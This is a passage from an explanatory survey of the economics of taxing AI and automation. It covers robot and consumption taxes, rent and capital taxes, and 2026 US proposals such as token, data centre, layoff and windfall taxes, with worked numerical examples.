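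Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia (2026) instead find that the market outcome is Pareto efficient. Automation can make workers poorer in their model too, but any policy that prevents the loss must hurt some other workers. On that view, supporters of a tax have to argue that the people it helps matter more, or need the money more, than the people it hurts.

### Steering invention towards tools that help workers

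A robot tax affects how many existing machines firms buy. Some economists would also use taxes and subsidies to influence what people invent. Acemoglu and Restrepo argued in *The Wrong Kind of AI?* (2020) that too much research goes into so-so automation, which adds little to output.

In *Steering Technological Progress*, Korinek and Stiglitz study when such steering is worthwhile. Suppose a laboratory can develop one of two programs. The first would replace medical secretaries, bringing the laboratory's owners $20 million and lowering wages by a total of $5 million. The second would help nurses diagnose more illnesses, bringing the owners $10 million and raising wages by a total of $4 million.

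The first project produces $1 million more in total than the nurses' software. If the government can move money at no cost, it should let the laboratory choose the first project and transfer $9 million to workers, which leaves the owners with $11 million. But if each dollar that reaches workers costs the owners $1.50, the transfer costs $13.5 million and leaves them with $6.5 million. The nurses' software would give workers the same $9 million and leave the owners with $10 million. Steering is therefore more useful where transfers are costly. Korinek and Stiglitz expect the value of steering to rise at first as technology reduces the value of labour, then to decline, at which point they think governments should rely more on redistribution.

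Costinot and Werning argue that unequal effects on wages are no reason to interfere with research. If the tax on each robot already reflects its effect on pay gaps, machines that widen the gaps will be less profitable to sell, and inventors will have a reason to develop others. This holds only if governments set the right tax on each new technology, and where they don't, steering research could still help.

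Either policy requires officials to predict how a technology will affect workers, which is often difficult. Raymond and Dillon found that GitHub Copilot led companies to hire fewer technical workers, although GitHub sold it as an assistant for programmers. An official could easily have classified it as a tool that helps them. The number of American weavers grew for decades, even though power looms looked like a threat to their jobs.

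Faivre and Cen say it is hard even to define which activities count as AI. They ask, for example, whether a tax on AI's electricity use should cover a search engine whose results help generate training data. If subsidies depended on helping workers, companies would also have a strong reason to describe every product as helping workers.

A narrower policy would avoid some of these problems. In *Can We Have Pro-Worker AI?* (2023), Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson propose public funding for research on tools that complement workers, and expert advice on which tools to adopt in publicly funded education and health care. Governments already have to choose tools for these services, so they could favour the ones that seem to help staff and would not need to classify every product on the market.

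### Where the models agree

These models generally favour slowing automation rather than stopping it. The exception is "The AI Layoff Trap", in which firms would collectively do best with no automation if each automated job lost them more in sales than it saved. The taxes mostly make up for things the government can't do directly, such as telling a machine operator from an engineer who works short hours, or lending enough to people who have lost their jobs. A country has less reason to tax machines if it supports displaced workers well in other ways.

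Most of the models also include reasons for a tax to shrink over time, as displaced workers retire or find new jobs, though in Thuemmel's published version a subsidy becomes a tax as robots get cheaper. The models differ far more on the size of the tax, which ranges from almost nothing to more than the cost of the AI.

A tax at the levels calculated for robots would raise very little money. Total pay is 245 times spending on robots, so a 3.7 percent tax on robots would raise about 0.015 percent of total pay, or $9 a year for each worker who earns $60,000. Spending on AI is already much larger, but a government that wanted to replace a substantial part of displaced workers' income would still need other taxes.

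## Taxing consumption, rents and capital as wages shrink

Modern governments raise most of their money by taxing what people earn and spend. Korinek and Lockwood examine what governments could tax if AI eroded both. In what they call a post-labour economy, people earn little from work but still account for nearly all consumption, so governments can tax their spending. In an AGI economy, AI systems, or a few owners who already have everything they want, put most output into building more AI. Little of it is consumed, so governments have to tax capital directly.

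Even a far smaller shift away from wages could strain public budgets. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) models the European Union, where taxes are higher on labour than on capital. In the main scenario, machines take over another 5 percent of tasks in private firms and 2.5 percent in public services. Output grows by 12 percent, but deficits widen by nearly 1 percent of output if tax rates stay the same. This happens because income moves to lightly taxed capital and people want more health care and education as they get richer. If governments instead held public services at today's level, deficits would shrink by 1.5 percent of output.

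### What a consumption tax collects

A constant consumption tax has the same effect as a tax on wages plus a one-time tax on existing wealth. Suppose a nurse has $120,000 in savings and will earn another $480,000 in her life, in today's value. If the government adds a 20 percent tax to shop prices, her $600,000 buys $500,000 worth of goods and the government collects $100,000. It could collect the same amount by taking a sixth of her wages ($80,000) and a sixth of her savings ($20,000). In general, a consumption tax at rate τ is equivalent to a tax of τ/(1 + τ) on wages and existing wealth.

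As wages shrink, the part of the consumption tax that falls on wealth matters more. A wage tax collects nothing from an heir who lives off his shares, but the consumption tax collects a sixth of everything he spends. It also collects a sixth of what a pensioner spends from savings on which she has already paid income tax. An unexpected rise in the consumption tax therefore acts as a less visible one-time levy on wealth. Few economists propose an open levy of this kind, because it looks like expropriation and people would expect the government to repeat it.

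Korinek and Lockwood prefer a consumption tax to a tax on the normal return because it doesn't penalise people for waiting to spend. Suppose someone can spend $6,000 today or invest it for thirty years at 5 percent. A 20 percent consumption tax reduces what she can buy by a sixth in either case. A 20 percent tax on the return takes nothing if she spends the money today. If she invests it, the tax lowers her return to 4 percent, so she can buy a quarter less after thirty years than she could without the tax, and the loss grows the longer she waits.

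In their model, a government could replace its tax on normal returns with a higher consumption tax without changing the incentive to work or making anybody worse off. The proof requires that people can borrow freely, that their earning power never changes relative to other people's, and that they all respond to interest rates in the same proportion. Displaced workers often don't meet the first two conditions. Carla, for example, has no savings, so she would pay the higher consumption tax without benefiting from a better return on savings. Bastani and Waldenström note that more recent research has found cases where taxing capital income improves both fairness and efficiency.

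### A 20 percent tax returned as equal payments

Consumption taxes generally take a larger share of income from poorer people, who spend nearly all their income, as Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) acknowledge in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*. But in their model, the tax narrows income gaps if the government returns the money in equal payments.

Suppose the government puts a 20 percent tax on everything a clerk, a nurse and a company owner buy, and divides the revenue equally among them. Each earns and saves as much as before.

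| | Clerk | Nurse | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | $20,000 | $60,000 | $160,000 |
| Savings that year | $0 | $10,000 | $80,000 |
| Goods bought without the tax | $20,000 | $50,000 | $80,000 |
| Equal payment | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Consumption tax | $5,000 | $10,000 | $15,000 |
| Goods bought with the tax and payment | $25,000 | $50,000 | $75,000 |

The tax takes 25 percent of the clerk's income and only 9 percent of the owner's, so the objection is correct about the tax alone. But the clerk gets back twice what she pays, so she can buy a quarter more than before. The owner pays the most in dollars, so he ends up worse off.

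If the government kept all the revenue, the clerk could buy only about $16,700 worth of goods. She would break even with a payment of $4,000. The government would then collect $27,000, pay out $12,000 and have $15,000 left for hospitals or pensions. A consumption tax can therefore replace some of the lost wage tax without making the clerk poorer, but only if the government doesn't pay out everything it collects.

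Korinek and Lockwood calculate that the United States would need a consumption tax of about 37.5 percent to replace all its current taxes, without funding any new payments.

### Where consumption taxes reach their limits

If nobody earned wages, a consumption tax at a constant rate would discourage neither work nor saving. In Korinek and Lockwood's model, the government could then set the rate high enough that, after it returned the money, everybody would consume almost the same amount.

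In practice, people would start to avoid the tax long before that. They could buy on the black market or do more for themselves, such as washing up by hand instead of buying a taxed dishwasher. Governments could reduce this problem by taxing some goods more than others, but most economists now think this isn't worth the trouble. Income that goes to foreign owners also escapes the tax because they spend it abroad, as Bastani and colleagues point out.

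Once the consumption tax is as high as a government can enforce, Korinek and Lockwood recommend adding a tax on the normal return to capital. The first percentage point hardly affects saving, but it moves money from people with large fortunes to people who have no wealth. As with robot taxes, the damage grows faster than the rate, which limits how high this tax should go.

### How to tax rent and leave the normal return alone

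Taxing rent is attractive at any stage because, as with the hospital café, it doesn't in theory discourage investment. But it is hard to tax the rent without also taxing the normal return.

A cash-flow tax does this by letting companies deduct the full cost of an investment immediately but not the interest they pay. The immediate deduction exempts the normal return, as it did for the insurer's software, and ending the interest deduction removes the subsidy for borrowing. Suppose the tax rate is 50 percent, a company spends $100 million on a data centre that lasts one year, and a normal return is 6 percent.

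| | Normal return only | Normal return and rent |
|---|---|---|
| Company's cost after the deduction | $50 million | $50 million |
| Revenue a year later | $106 million | $150 million |
| Tax | $53 million | $75 million |
| Company keeps | $53 million | $75 million |
| Company's return on its own money | 6% | 50% |
| Government's gain, after 6% interest on its $50 million | $0 | $22 million |

The company's rate of return is the same as it would be without the tax, so every project that was worth building is still worth building. In effect, the government pays half the cost and takes half the proceeds. It gains $22 million when the data centre earns $44 million of rent, and nothing when the data centre earns only a normal return.

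The government also has to share losses. If the company has no other profits from which to deduct the $100 million, the government has to send it $50 million in cash. Voters may not like the treasury paying AI companies that lose money, and Korinek and Lockwood accept that treating gains and losses equally is difficult in practice.

Without those cheques, a rent tax can easily become a tax on risk. Suppose investors put $100 million into each of ten AI start-ups. Nine fail and one returns $1,060 million. Together the investors have earned 6 percent, the normal return, so there is no rent. But an official who looks only at the survivor sees $954 million of rent, because a normal return on $100 million would have brought in only $106 million. If the government takes half of that rent and refunds nobody, the investors are left with $583 million of their original $1 billion, and they won't finance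 the next ten. Under a true cash-flow tax, the government would contribute $500 million at the start and collect $530 million, and the investors would still earn 6 percent.

The leading AI companies survived a similar contest, and nobody knows what return their early investors expected. Some of their profit may also come from a real monopoly. Korinek and Lockwood argue that if a government can't separate rent from the normal return and has to tax both at one rate, that rate should be higher than it would be without rent, because the part of the tax that falls on rent does no harm.

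Land is easier to identify, and its owners can't produce less of it in response to a tax. Korinek and Lockwood add radio spectrum, satellite orbits and perhaps some unique datasets. But natural resources, including land outside cities, earn only about 5 percent of world income, according to *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025). Even taxing away all of that income would replace only a fraction of current revenue.

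### Harvesting an AI economy

A consumption tax is delayed when people save, and it is never collected if they never spend. Korinek and Lockwood model this problem with an AI system that owns all the capital. Each year it uses part of its output for its own purposes, which the government can't tax and people don't enjoy, and reinvests the rest. People live entirely on the tax. The government has to choose how much of the capital stock to take each year, and the more it leaves, the faster the stock grows.

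Let G be the factor by which the stock would grow in a year without the tax, after the AI system's own spending. Let τ be the share of the enlarged stock that the government takes. Let β be the discount factor, which measures how much people care about next year compared with this year. The best tax rate follows in three steps:

1. The government leaves a share 1 − τ each year, so the payment t years from now is proportional to τ × (1 − τ)^t × G^t.
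2. Suppose people value each payment by its logarithm, so that doubling it is worth as much to the rich as to the poor. Adding up all future years gives a total value of ln τ/(1 − β) + β ln(1 − τ)/(1 − β)², plus a term that doesn't depend on τ.
3. This total is highest where 1/τ = β/((1 − β)(1 − τ)), which simplifies to τ = 1 − β.

If people value next year at 96 percent of this year, the best rate is 4 percent. More patient people, who valued it at 99 percent, would take only 1 percent and let the stock grow. The growth rate doesn't change the best rate. Faster growth makes waiting more rewarding, but it also makes future people richer and less in need of the money, and these two effects cancel out.

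This tax is much heavier than a 4 percent tax on profits because it applies to the whole stock of capital. If $1 trillion of AI capital grows by 20 percent in a year, the government takes 4 percent of $1.2 trillion, or $48 billion, which is nearly a quarter of the year's growth.

The effects no longer cancel if people prefer steadier consumption and are less willing to give up income now for more later. Korinek and Lockwood measure this willingness with σ, which equals 1 in the logarithmic case. The general formula is:

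τ = 1 − β^σ × G^(σ − 1)

With σ at 0.5, β at 0.96 and G at 1.2, the rate is about 11 percent. Faster growth now justifies a higher tax, because future people will be rich anyway. For $1 trillion of AI capital, the payments would be:

| Tax rate | Payment in the first year | Payment 20 years later |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | $48 billion | about $810 billion |
| 10.6% | $127 billion | about $520 billion |
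| 16.7% | $200 billion | $200 billion |

The lowest rate pays the most after about 14 years, and the highest takes all the growth, so its payments never rise.

The formula depends on the strong assumptions that the AI system spends the same share on its own purposes whatever the tax, that it can't move its capital elsewhere, and that its welfare doesn't count. The model has only one representative person, so it can't show how to divide the money. The tax rate also never changes. Korinek and Lockwood suggest that corporate tax could provide the legal basis for a harvesting tax, since it already applies to entities that aren't people. But today's corporate tax largely exempts the normal return on capital, which a harvesting tax would have to cover.

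### Displaced workers and political legitimacy

In his published comment on Korinek and Lockwood's paper, Weinzierl agrees that governments will probably rely more on consumption taxes but sees little need for new kinds of tax. Most rich countries already tax consumption through a value-added tax, and even the US income tax works somewhat like a consumption tax for most households, because they can deduct many kinds of saving. If AI makes a country very rich, a low tax rate may be enough, and taxing some goods imperfectly would do little harm. Korinek and Lockwood accept some of this in the final version of their paper, describing present tax systems as relatively well placed in important ways.

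Weinzierl is more worried about the move from an economy in which most adults work to one in which few do. He doubts that a universal basic income would be enough to keep such a society healthy. He suggests that governments could use consumption tax revenue to top up people's earnings, including for meaningful activities that are unpaid today. They could also invest in new fields, such as space, that might create work for people.

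Korinek and Lockwood cite research against making payments conditional on work unless work has benefits that people overlook when deciding whether to work. These might include friendships, a daily routine or a more stable society. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether people who could live without working would recognise these benefits.

If people still control AI in an AGI economy, Weinzierl expects taxing capital to be fairly easy, because losing a little investment would hardly matter amid such abundance. Most countries already tax dividends and corporate profits despite the theoretical case against it, which he takes as support for his legitimacy argument for taxing capital. But countries may also tax profits to stop owners from relabelling their wages as profits. If people don't control AI, he asks why AI would let them tax it. The harvesting model can't be used to answer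 this, because it assumes that the government can always collect taxes.

### Progressive taxes on capital

A flat consumption tax with equal payments to everyone could make spending more equal and still leave a few families owning every data centre and robot factory. This concentration of ownership is the main reason Trammell and Patel want a global tax on capital, with higher rates for larger fortunes.

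Trammell and Patel start from Thomas Piketty's *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013). Piketty argued that the rich save more and earn higher returns, so their fortunes tend to outgrow the economy. He proposed a global wealth tax, with an illustrative rate of 1 percent on wealth between €1 million and €5 million and 2 percent above that. They think he was wrong about the past. As owners accumulated machines, workers became scarcer relative to them, so wages rose and the return on each machine fell. But if robots can operate the machines, this would stop happening, and Piketty's prediction could come true.

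Trammell and Patel concede that a flat consumption tax would be more efficient than a capital tax in a fully automated economy. They also expect a capital tax to do more harm than it does today, because growth would depend mainly on saving rather than new inventions, so less saving would permanently slow growth. They would accept that harm to keep ownership, and with it political power, widely spread. They particularly favour taxing large inheritances. About half of what people leave to their heirs is money they didn't live long enough to spend, so taxing inheritances should discourage saving less than other capital taxes would.

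Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, replies that a capital tax would hurt workers as long as people still work. Suppose savers insist on 4 percent after tax. If the government takes 20 percent of the return, machines have to earn 5 percent before tax. Companies build fewer machines until the remaining ones earn that much, and workers with fewer machines produce less and earn less. In the long run, wages fall by more than the tax raises, so workers as a group would lose even if they received all the revenue. A worldwide agreement would keep savers from moving their money abroad, but they could still spend it instead of investing it.

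He also doubts that workers' share of income will fall to zero. AI chips might lose 30 percent of their value each year as better ones appear. If savers also want a 3 percent return, each additional chip has to earn 33 percent of its price a year, however many chips there already are. Otherwise investment levels off, and wages keep some share of income.

Albrecht's argument is strongest for normal returns during a long transition. It doesn't apply to rent, because owners would accept a smaller share of it, and it weakens as wages make up less of people's income. Trammell and Patel's case is strongest in the fully automated economy that Albrecht considers unlikely.

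A wealth tax also takes a larger share of people's income than its rate suggests. Crooked Timber's *Which inequalities matter and which taxes are appropriate?* (2015) points out that if property earns 5 percent a year, a 2 percent wealth tax takes 40 percent of the income and could substantially reduce investment. An investor who regularly earns 20 percent would lose only 10 percent of her income. If Piketty is right that the richest earn the highest returns, a flat wealth tax takes the smallest share of income from the people it is meant for, which is one reason to make the rates progressive. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, says that European wealth taxes raised little money and accumulated exemptions.

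*Capital Taxation in the Middle of History* (Hemel 2024) explains why theory gives so little help in setting the capital tax rate. Before anyone has saved anything, a standard result puts the best rate at zero. After everyone has finished saving, the best rate is 100 percent, because the tax can no longer discourage saving. Governments always act between these two points, when some saving has been done and some is still to come. A surprise tax on today's AI shareholders wouldn't undo the data centres they have already paid for, but investors deciding whether to fund new ones would expect another surprise tax.

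### Partial and full automation compared

Growiec and colleagues compare these taxes in a single model, assuming that the government returns the revenue in equal payments. They also include universal basic capital, which gives everybody a share of capital that they can't sell. The table shows the long-run effects.

| Policy | Gaps in ownership | Gaps in income |
|---|---|---|
| Universal basic capital | Smaller | Smaller |
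| Tax on capital, including computers and robots | Unchanged | Smaller |
| Tax on consumption, land or energy | Unchanged | Somewhat smaller |
| Token tax | Unchanged | Unchanged |

The order is the same under partial and full automation, but the choice matters more under full automation because wages no longer spread income widely. People's incomes then depend on how much capital they own and how much the government redistributes.

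The token tax ranks last in the long run because Growiec and colleagues expect AI software to become abundant while computers and robots remain scarce, so the income goes to whoever owns the hardware. In the short run, they find that a token tax could reduce inequality more than a capital tax, since so few people own the AI companies. For the long-run result, they also treat a token tax as a tax on software alone. But the price of a token also covers chips and electricity, so the tax would fall partly on the scarce hardware.

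Growiec and colleagues prefer capital taxes to consumption taxes, whereas Korinek and Lockwood prefer consumption taxes until AI absorbs most output. Much of the difference comes from what the two models include. Growiec and colleagues deliberately leave out how people decide what to save, so their ranking reflects how far each policy narrows the gaps but not how much it reduces growth.

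## Proposed taxes on AI companies and AI use

In 2026, American politicians and executives proposed dozens of ways to tax AI. Ramzanali lists 34, including a fee for the water that data centres use and a tax on robotaxis. Some, such as higher taxes on capital gains, would apply far beyond AI. Most of the proposals aimed at AI itself would tax one of five things.

| What the government taxes | Who sends in the money | What officials measure | How a firm could pay less |
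|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Companies that sell AI, or that run it themselves | The number or value of tokens | Change what counts as a token, or run a free model on its own computers |
| AI revenue | Companies that sell AI | Sales of AI services | Sell AI in a bundle and assign most of the price to something else |
| Chips and data centres | Data centre operators, chip importers and exporters | Equipment, electricity or receipts | Build in another state or country |
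| Layoffs | Employers | Dismissals | Leave posts empty when people quit |
| Windfall profits | Companies with unusually high profits | Profit above a benchmark | Spend more, or report the profit abroad |

Ramzanali also lists data taxes that model makers, platforms and data brokers would pay. These might appeal to people who think developers owe the public something for the material they train models on, but officials would have to put a value on everything from novels to shopping records.

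Supporters usually want a tax on AI both to raise money and to discourage employers from replacing people. These aims conflict, because a tax that prevented every replacement would raise nothing. Elena Patel and Tracy Gordon of Brookings warn that a tax on AI could slow its adoption and still raise too little to fix the government's debt, Leddy reports in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*.

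### The AI Tax and Work Protection Act

The most detailed plan in Congress is the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), which the Democrats Greg Casar, Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs introduced on 6 August. It would apply to companies that develop, modify or sell access to certain foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. According to PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary of the bill, each company would calculate two amounts a year and pay the larger:

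Token amount = 2% × the market value of the tokens it processed

Revenue amount = 3% × (its sales of AI services + certain transactions with related companies)

A company that processes $10 billion worth of tokens and sells them all at that price would have a token amount of $200 million and a revenue amount of $300 million, so it would pay the larger, $300 million. If it gave half the tokens away, its sales would fall to $5 billion and its revenue amount to $150 million, so it would pay the token amount of $200 million. A company pays the token amount only when its tokens are worth more than one and a half times its taxable sales.

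In an interview reproduced in TaxProf Blog's *The AI Token Tax*, Casar gave a different reason for the double test. He wants to stop companies from escaping the tax by redefining the token. But a tax on the tokens' value already prevents that, because a company that made each token twice as long would process half as many, each worth twice as much. The double test is more useful against companies that give AI away.

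Taxing value also avoids a problem with fixed charges per token, which The AI Daily Brief points out would become confiscatory as prices fell. When the price of GPT-3.5-level models fell from $20 to 7 cents per million tokens, a charge of $1 per million would have risen from 5 percent of the price to about 1,400 percent, while a 2 percent tax on value would have fallen with the price.

The starting rates apply while U-4, an unemployment measure, is at or below 5 percent. Above 5 percent, formulas in the bill raise both rates as U-4 rises. U-4 includes everyone counted in the ordinary unemployment rate plus "discouraged" workers, who have given up looking because they think there is no job for them. It is usually a few tenths of a point higher than the ordinary rate, which was 4.2 percent in September 2026, so a company would pay the starting rates today.

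Unemployment is a poor measure of AI's effect on jobs. A financial crisis kept U-4 above 5 percent from early 2008 until about 2017, and Casar's bill would have charged AI companies extra for that whole period. U-4 could also miss people displaced by AI, such as graduates who take shop work because nobody is hiring junior programmers. Casar may not mind charging AI companies extra during a recession, since people who lose their jobs then need help too.

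The bill excludes some research and non-profit uses. The tax would apply to transactions starting a year after the bill became law, and the Treasury could suspend or adjust it in an extraordinary national emergency. All the revenue would go into a trust fund, mainly for creating jobs.

Casar's earlier plan, described in The American Prospect in May, would have measured computing power as well as tokens and charged more for AI that big corporations use. He compared its changing rate to the Universal Service Fund, a charge on telephone companies that officials adjust every quarter to cover the cost of cheap telephone service for poor households. A rate set that way would follow the programme's costs more closely than one tied to U-4.

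### Other plans to tax AI use and sales

Several candidates for office put token taxes in their campaign plans. Mallory McMorrow, a Michigan state senator, proposed a token tax on commercial uses of AI that would pay for apprenticeships, as Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) reported. The billionaire Tom Steyer, a candidate for governor of California, wanted to tax tokens and pay the money to Californians. Gadget Review's *California Billionaire Wants to Tax AI by the Token* noted that his rates were still negotiable and that he was trailing in the polls.

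Alex Bores, a New York state assemblyman then running for Congress, proposed an "AI Dividend" in April and called it an insurance policy. Blockchain.News' *NY Lawmaker Proposes AI Dividend Tax to Fund Direct Payments to Americans* reports that the payments would begin only once AI had displaced a meaningful amount of labour. The money would come from a tax on AI use, stakes in AI companies and changes to how the government taxes labour compared with capital.

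Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii drafted a progressive excise tax on AI companies' revenue, according to *AI Tax Coming?* (Kumaresan, 2026). Companies could not deduct the tax from their taxable profits, which would make it more expensive for profitable companies. If a $3 million tax were deductible, it would cost a profitable company only $2.37 million, because the deduction would save $630,000 in profit tax at the 21 percent rate. Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona introduced a bill in September to make the companies that benefit most from AI finance a trust fund for workers, according to *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (Sen. Mark Kelly, 2026). The Tax Foundation found that his earlier plan for such a fund had left the choice of tax open and suggested taxing either the industry's profits or its revenues.

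Some of the proposals come from people who would have to pay. Osmonbekov reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said the government could take 3 percent of the revenue from model use. In June 2026 he suggested funding a universal basic income by taxing "relevant companies" or raising the capital gains tax, according to *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself to pay for the jobs* (Huamani, 2026). Anthropic's policy framework mentions basic income and similar measures only for "unprecedented" unemployment, well above 10 percent, whereas Casar would start collecting now. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI answered when Fortune asked whether they supported the taxes proposed in Congress.

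According to Roll Call, Amodei has also warned billionaires that if they don't support a good version of such a tax, they will get a bad one "designed by a mob".

Bill Gates wants to tax both tokens and robots. According to OnLabor, a blog about labour law, the reasoning is that the price of a token is in effect a wage for machine labour, but employers pay payroll tax only on human labour. Gabriel Weinberg, who founded the search company DuckDuckGo, said that his company would pay a 10 percent tax on its own token use. In *Start collecting an AI "token tax" now*, he argues for collecting the money first and deciding later how to spend it. That would avoid a long dispute about spending, but any Congress short of money would be tempted to use a large fund with no fixed purpose.

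### What a 3 percent tax would raise

State unemployment benefits cost very roughly $40 billion a year when unemployment is low. A 3 percent tax on OpenAI's 2025 sales of about $13 billion would have raised $390 million, or about 1 percent of the cost of those benefits. The table also shows larger totals because AI sales have grown a lot since then, and Google, Microsoft and others would pay the tax too.

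| Taxable AI sales in a year | Revenue at 3% | Share of $40 billion in benefits |
|---|---|---|
| $13 billion | $0.4 billion | 1% |
| $100 billion | $3 billion | 7.5% |
| $333 billion | $10 billion | 25% |
| $1.33 trillion | $40 billion | 100% |

The third row matches the investor Mark Cuban's estimate that his own version of a token tax would raise about $10 billion a year at first, according to CryptoNewz's *Shark Tank Billionaire Mark Cuban Proposes Federal AI Token Tax*.

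The government would gain less than these amounts because a tax on sales lowers taxable profits and wages. Official estimates usually subtract about a quarter to account for this.

Benefits cost more when unemployment rises. In the 2010 budget year, with unemployment near 10 percent, they cost the federal and state governments about $160 billion. Raising that much from $333 billion of AI sales would require a 48 percent tax, even if the tax didn't reduce sales. A tax like Casar's could pay for a useful programme today, but it could pay for benefits during mass unemployment only if AI sales were several times larger by then. Sales could grow that much, because AI that could put tens of millions of people out of work would probably sell very well.

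A 3 percent rate would also do little to protect jobs. In the earlier example, an insurer could hire a claims clerk for $100,000 or buy software for $90,000. If the seller passed on the whole tax, the software would cost $92,700, and the insurer would still buy it. Even Weinberg's 10 percent would raise the price only to $99,000. Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) says the tax would help cancel out the tax break for automating a job. However, the government collects about $23,500 in taxes on the clerk's pay and would collect only $2,700 on the software.

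Whether 3 percent is too low depends on the reason for the tax. That rate is within the 1 to 3.7 percent range that Costinot and Werning calculated for robots, though robots may affect pay gaps differently than AI does. In the example based on "The AI Layoff Trap", AI cost $15,000 for each automated job, so a 3 percent tax would be $450, but the best tax was $15,750.

### Chips, electricity and data centres

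Tax officials can find a data centre much more easily than they can check a count of tokens, because it occupies a large building and a meter already records its electricity use.

Virginia, which has more data centres than any other state, became the first to tax their electricity, according to TaxProf Blog's *Virginia Rewrites the Tax Bargain for AI Data Centers* (2026). The rate is 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, and the state can collect at most $600 million a year for two years, as Particle News' *Virginia Democrats Strike Deal to Temporarily Tax Data Center Power* reported when legislators reached the deal. Legislators kept a sales tax exemption worth nearly $2 billion a year for data centre equipment, so the industry still receives a net tax break of about $1.4 billion.

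Andrea Salinas, a Democrat from Oregon, introduced a bill for a similar federal tax in August. It would charge 1 cent per kilowatt-hour at data centres with more than 1 megawatt of capacity. Leddy reports her estimate that the tax would raise $1.76 billion a year. That implies taxed electricity use of 176 billion kilowatt-hours, the amount Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated American data centres used in 2023. They use more now, so her estimate is probably too low.

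An electricity tax of this size would hardly affect the price of AI. An advanced chip and its share of the server and cooling might draw 1.4 kilowatts around the clock, or about 12,300 kilowatt-hours a year. The tax on that would be $123, while the chip costs around $30,000. The tax would also apply to data centres that stream films or store hospital records. It makes more sense as a way to charge data centres for straining the grid than as a way to slow automation. Senator Elizabeth Warren proposed taxing data centres' energy use in May, along with a wealth tax and a minimum tax on corporations, to pay for health care, education and jobs.

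A white paper by the Democratic staff of the Senate Finance Committee (2026) proposed a tax on the gross receipts of data centres in the United States, on top of a higher corporate tax rate. In October, Ron Wyden, the committee's senior Democrat, released draft legislation that would tax data centres' receipts and deny them several tax breaks, including the immediate deduction of equipment costs and the research credit (Senate Finance Committee, *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security*, 2026).

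A tax on receipts ignores costs, so it can be very heavy for a business with thin margins. Michel (2026), of the Cato Institute, warns that Wyden's "low single-digit rate" could take more than 100 percent of profits. For example, an operator with receipts of $100 million and costs of $98 million would owe $3 million under a 3 percent tax, more than its $2 million profit. But if every operator faced the same tax, they could all raise their prices, and customers would pay much of the tax. Michel's warning applies best to operators with long contracts at fixed prices, or with competitors abroad.

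Ending the immediate deduction would only delay companies' tax savings. For a company that buys $100 million of servers, switching to the ordinary five-year schedule would cost about $2 million at 6 percent interest, much like a 2 percent tax on servers. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, introduced a bill in July that would end the immediate deduction for data centres without adding a new tax.

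Groups that favour low taxes disagree about these tax breaks. Tax Foundation analysts, whom Leddy quotes, want every business to deduct its investments in the same way and would tax the resulting profits instead. They expect data centre operators to build abroad if the government singles them out. Scott Lincicome of Cato also worries about driving data centres overseas, but he would start by abolishing their subsidies. He expects companies to build them anyway, in which case states are giving up a lot of revenue without gaining any data centres.

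Governments can also tax AI chips. Ramzanali lists a tax on computer equipment and a tariff or export fee on AI chips. The US government has already experimented with an export fee. In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give it 15 percent of their revenue from certain chip sales to China. A tax on chips is hard to avoid at the border, but it raises the cost of computing equally for medical research and for automating clerical work.

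### Layoffs

Employers would pay the automation taxes that Ramzanali groups together, which include a layoff tax, a surcharge for displaced workers, a robot tax, and equal tax rates for labour and capital. The layoff tax most directly targets the decision to dismiss a worker.

AI has so far reduced hiring more than it has increased dismissals, as Raymond and Dillon found at companies that bought Copilot. A layoff tax would have raised no revenue from the drop in hiring, and might have worsened it by making new staff riskier to hire.

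If the tax applied only to layoffs that AI caused, officials would also have to establish the cause. Companies that now blame AI for job cuts would stop once doing so raised their taxes. Osmonbekov describes two bills that would at least collect better information. One, which Jacobs helped introduce, would require large employers and federal agencies to disclose AI-related layoffs. The other, the bipartisan AI Workforce PREPARE Act, would improve federal tracking of layoffs in which AI was a substantial factor. Both would work better before a tax than after it, because the tax would give employers a reason to report fewer AI-related layoffs.

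Congress could instead give a tax credit to companies that train their workers in AI. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, proposed a credit that would cover 30 percent of the training cost, up to $2,500 a year per employee. Some of the money would go to companies that would have trained their workers anyway.

### Windfall profits

A windfall tax applies to profit above some benchmark, such as what a company earned before a war or a boom. The United States taxed "excess profits" in both world wars. For AI, the obvious candidate is Nvidia, whose profit rose from about $10 billion in the year to January 2022 to $73 billion in the year to January 2025. With the earlier figure as the benchmark, a 25 percent tax on the excess would have raised nearly $16 billion in the later year. A 3 percent tax on AI sales would raise as much only if those sales exceeded $500 billion.

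The weak point of a windfall tax is the benchmark for normal profit. A company's earlier profits would be too low a benchmark for Nvidia, which would have grown somewhat without the AI boom and earned part of its profit by betting on AI chips years before they were popular. A company founded in 2021 has no earlier profits to compare with. The government could use a normal return on investment as the benchmark instead, but the windfall tax would then become a tax on economic rent, which again measures returns only at the companies that survived.

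OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would have paid little or nothing under a tax on profits, since they were not yet profitable. This is the strongest practical argument for taxing tokens or revenue instead. Casar argues that his tax would work even if employers dismissed people before any AI company made a profit. But a tax on sales increases the losses of an unprofitable company. Large companies can absorb those losses more easily than start-ups, so the tax could protect the leading developers from new competitors.

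Much of the gain for AI companies' shareholders has come from rising share prices. Leddy reports that analysts at the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy want to tax such gains as they build up, or when the owner's heirs receive them. The institute describes three uses of the taxing power: sharing income more fairly, addressing specific harms from AI, and acquiring a public stake in AI companies. Its brief for Congress doesn't recommend any particular approach. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed acquiring a public stake through a one-time 50 percent levy on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

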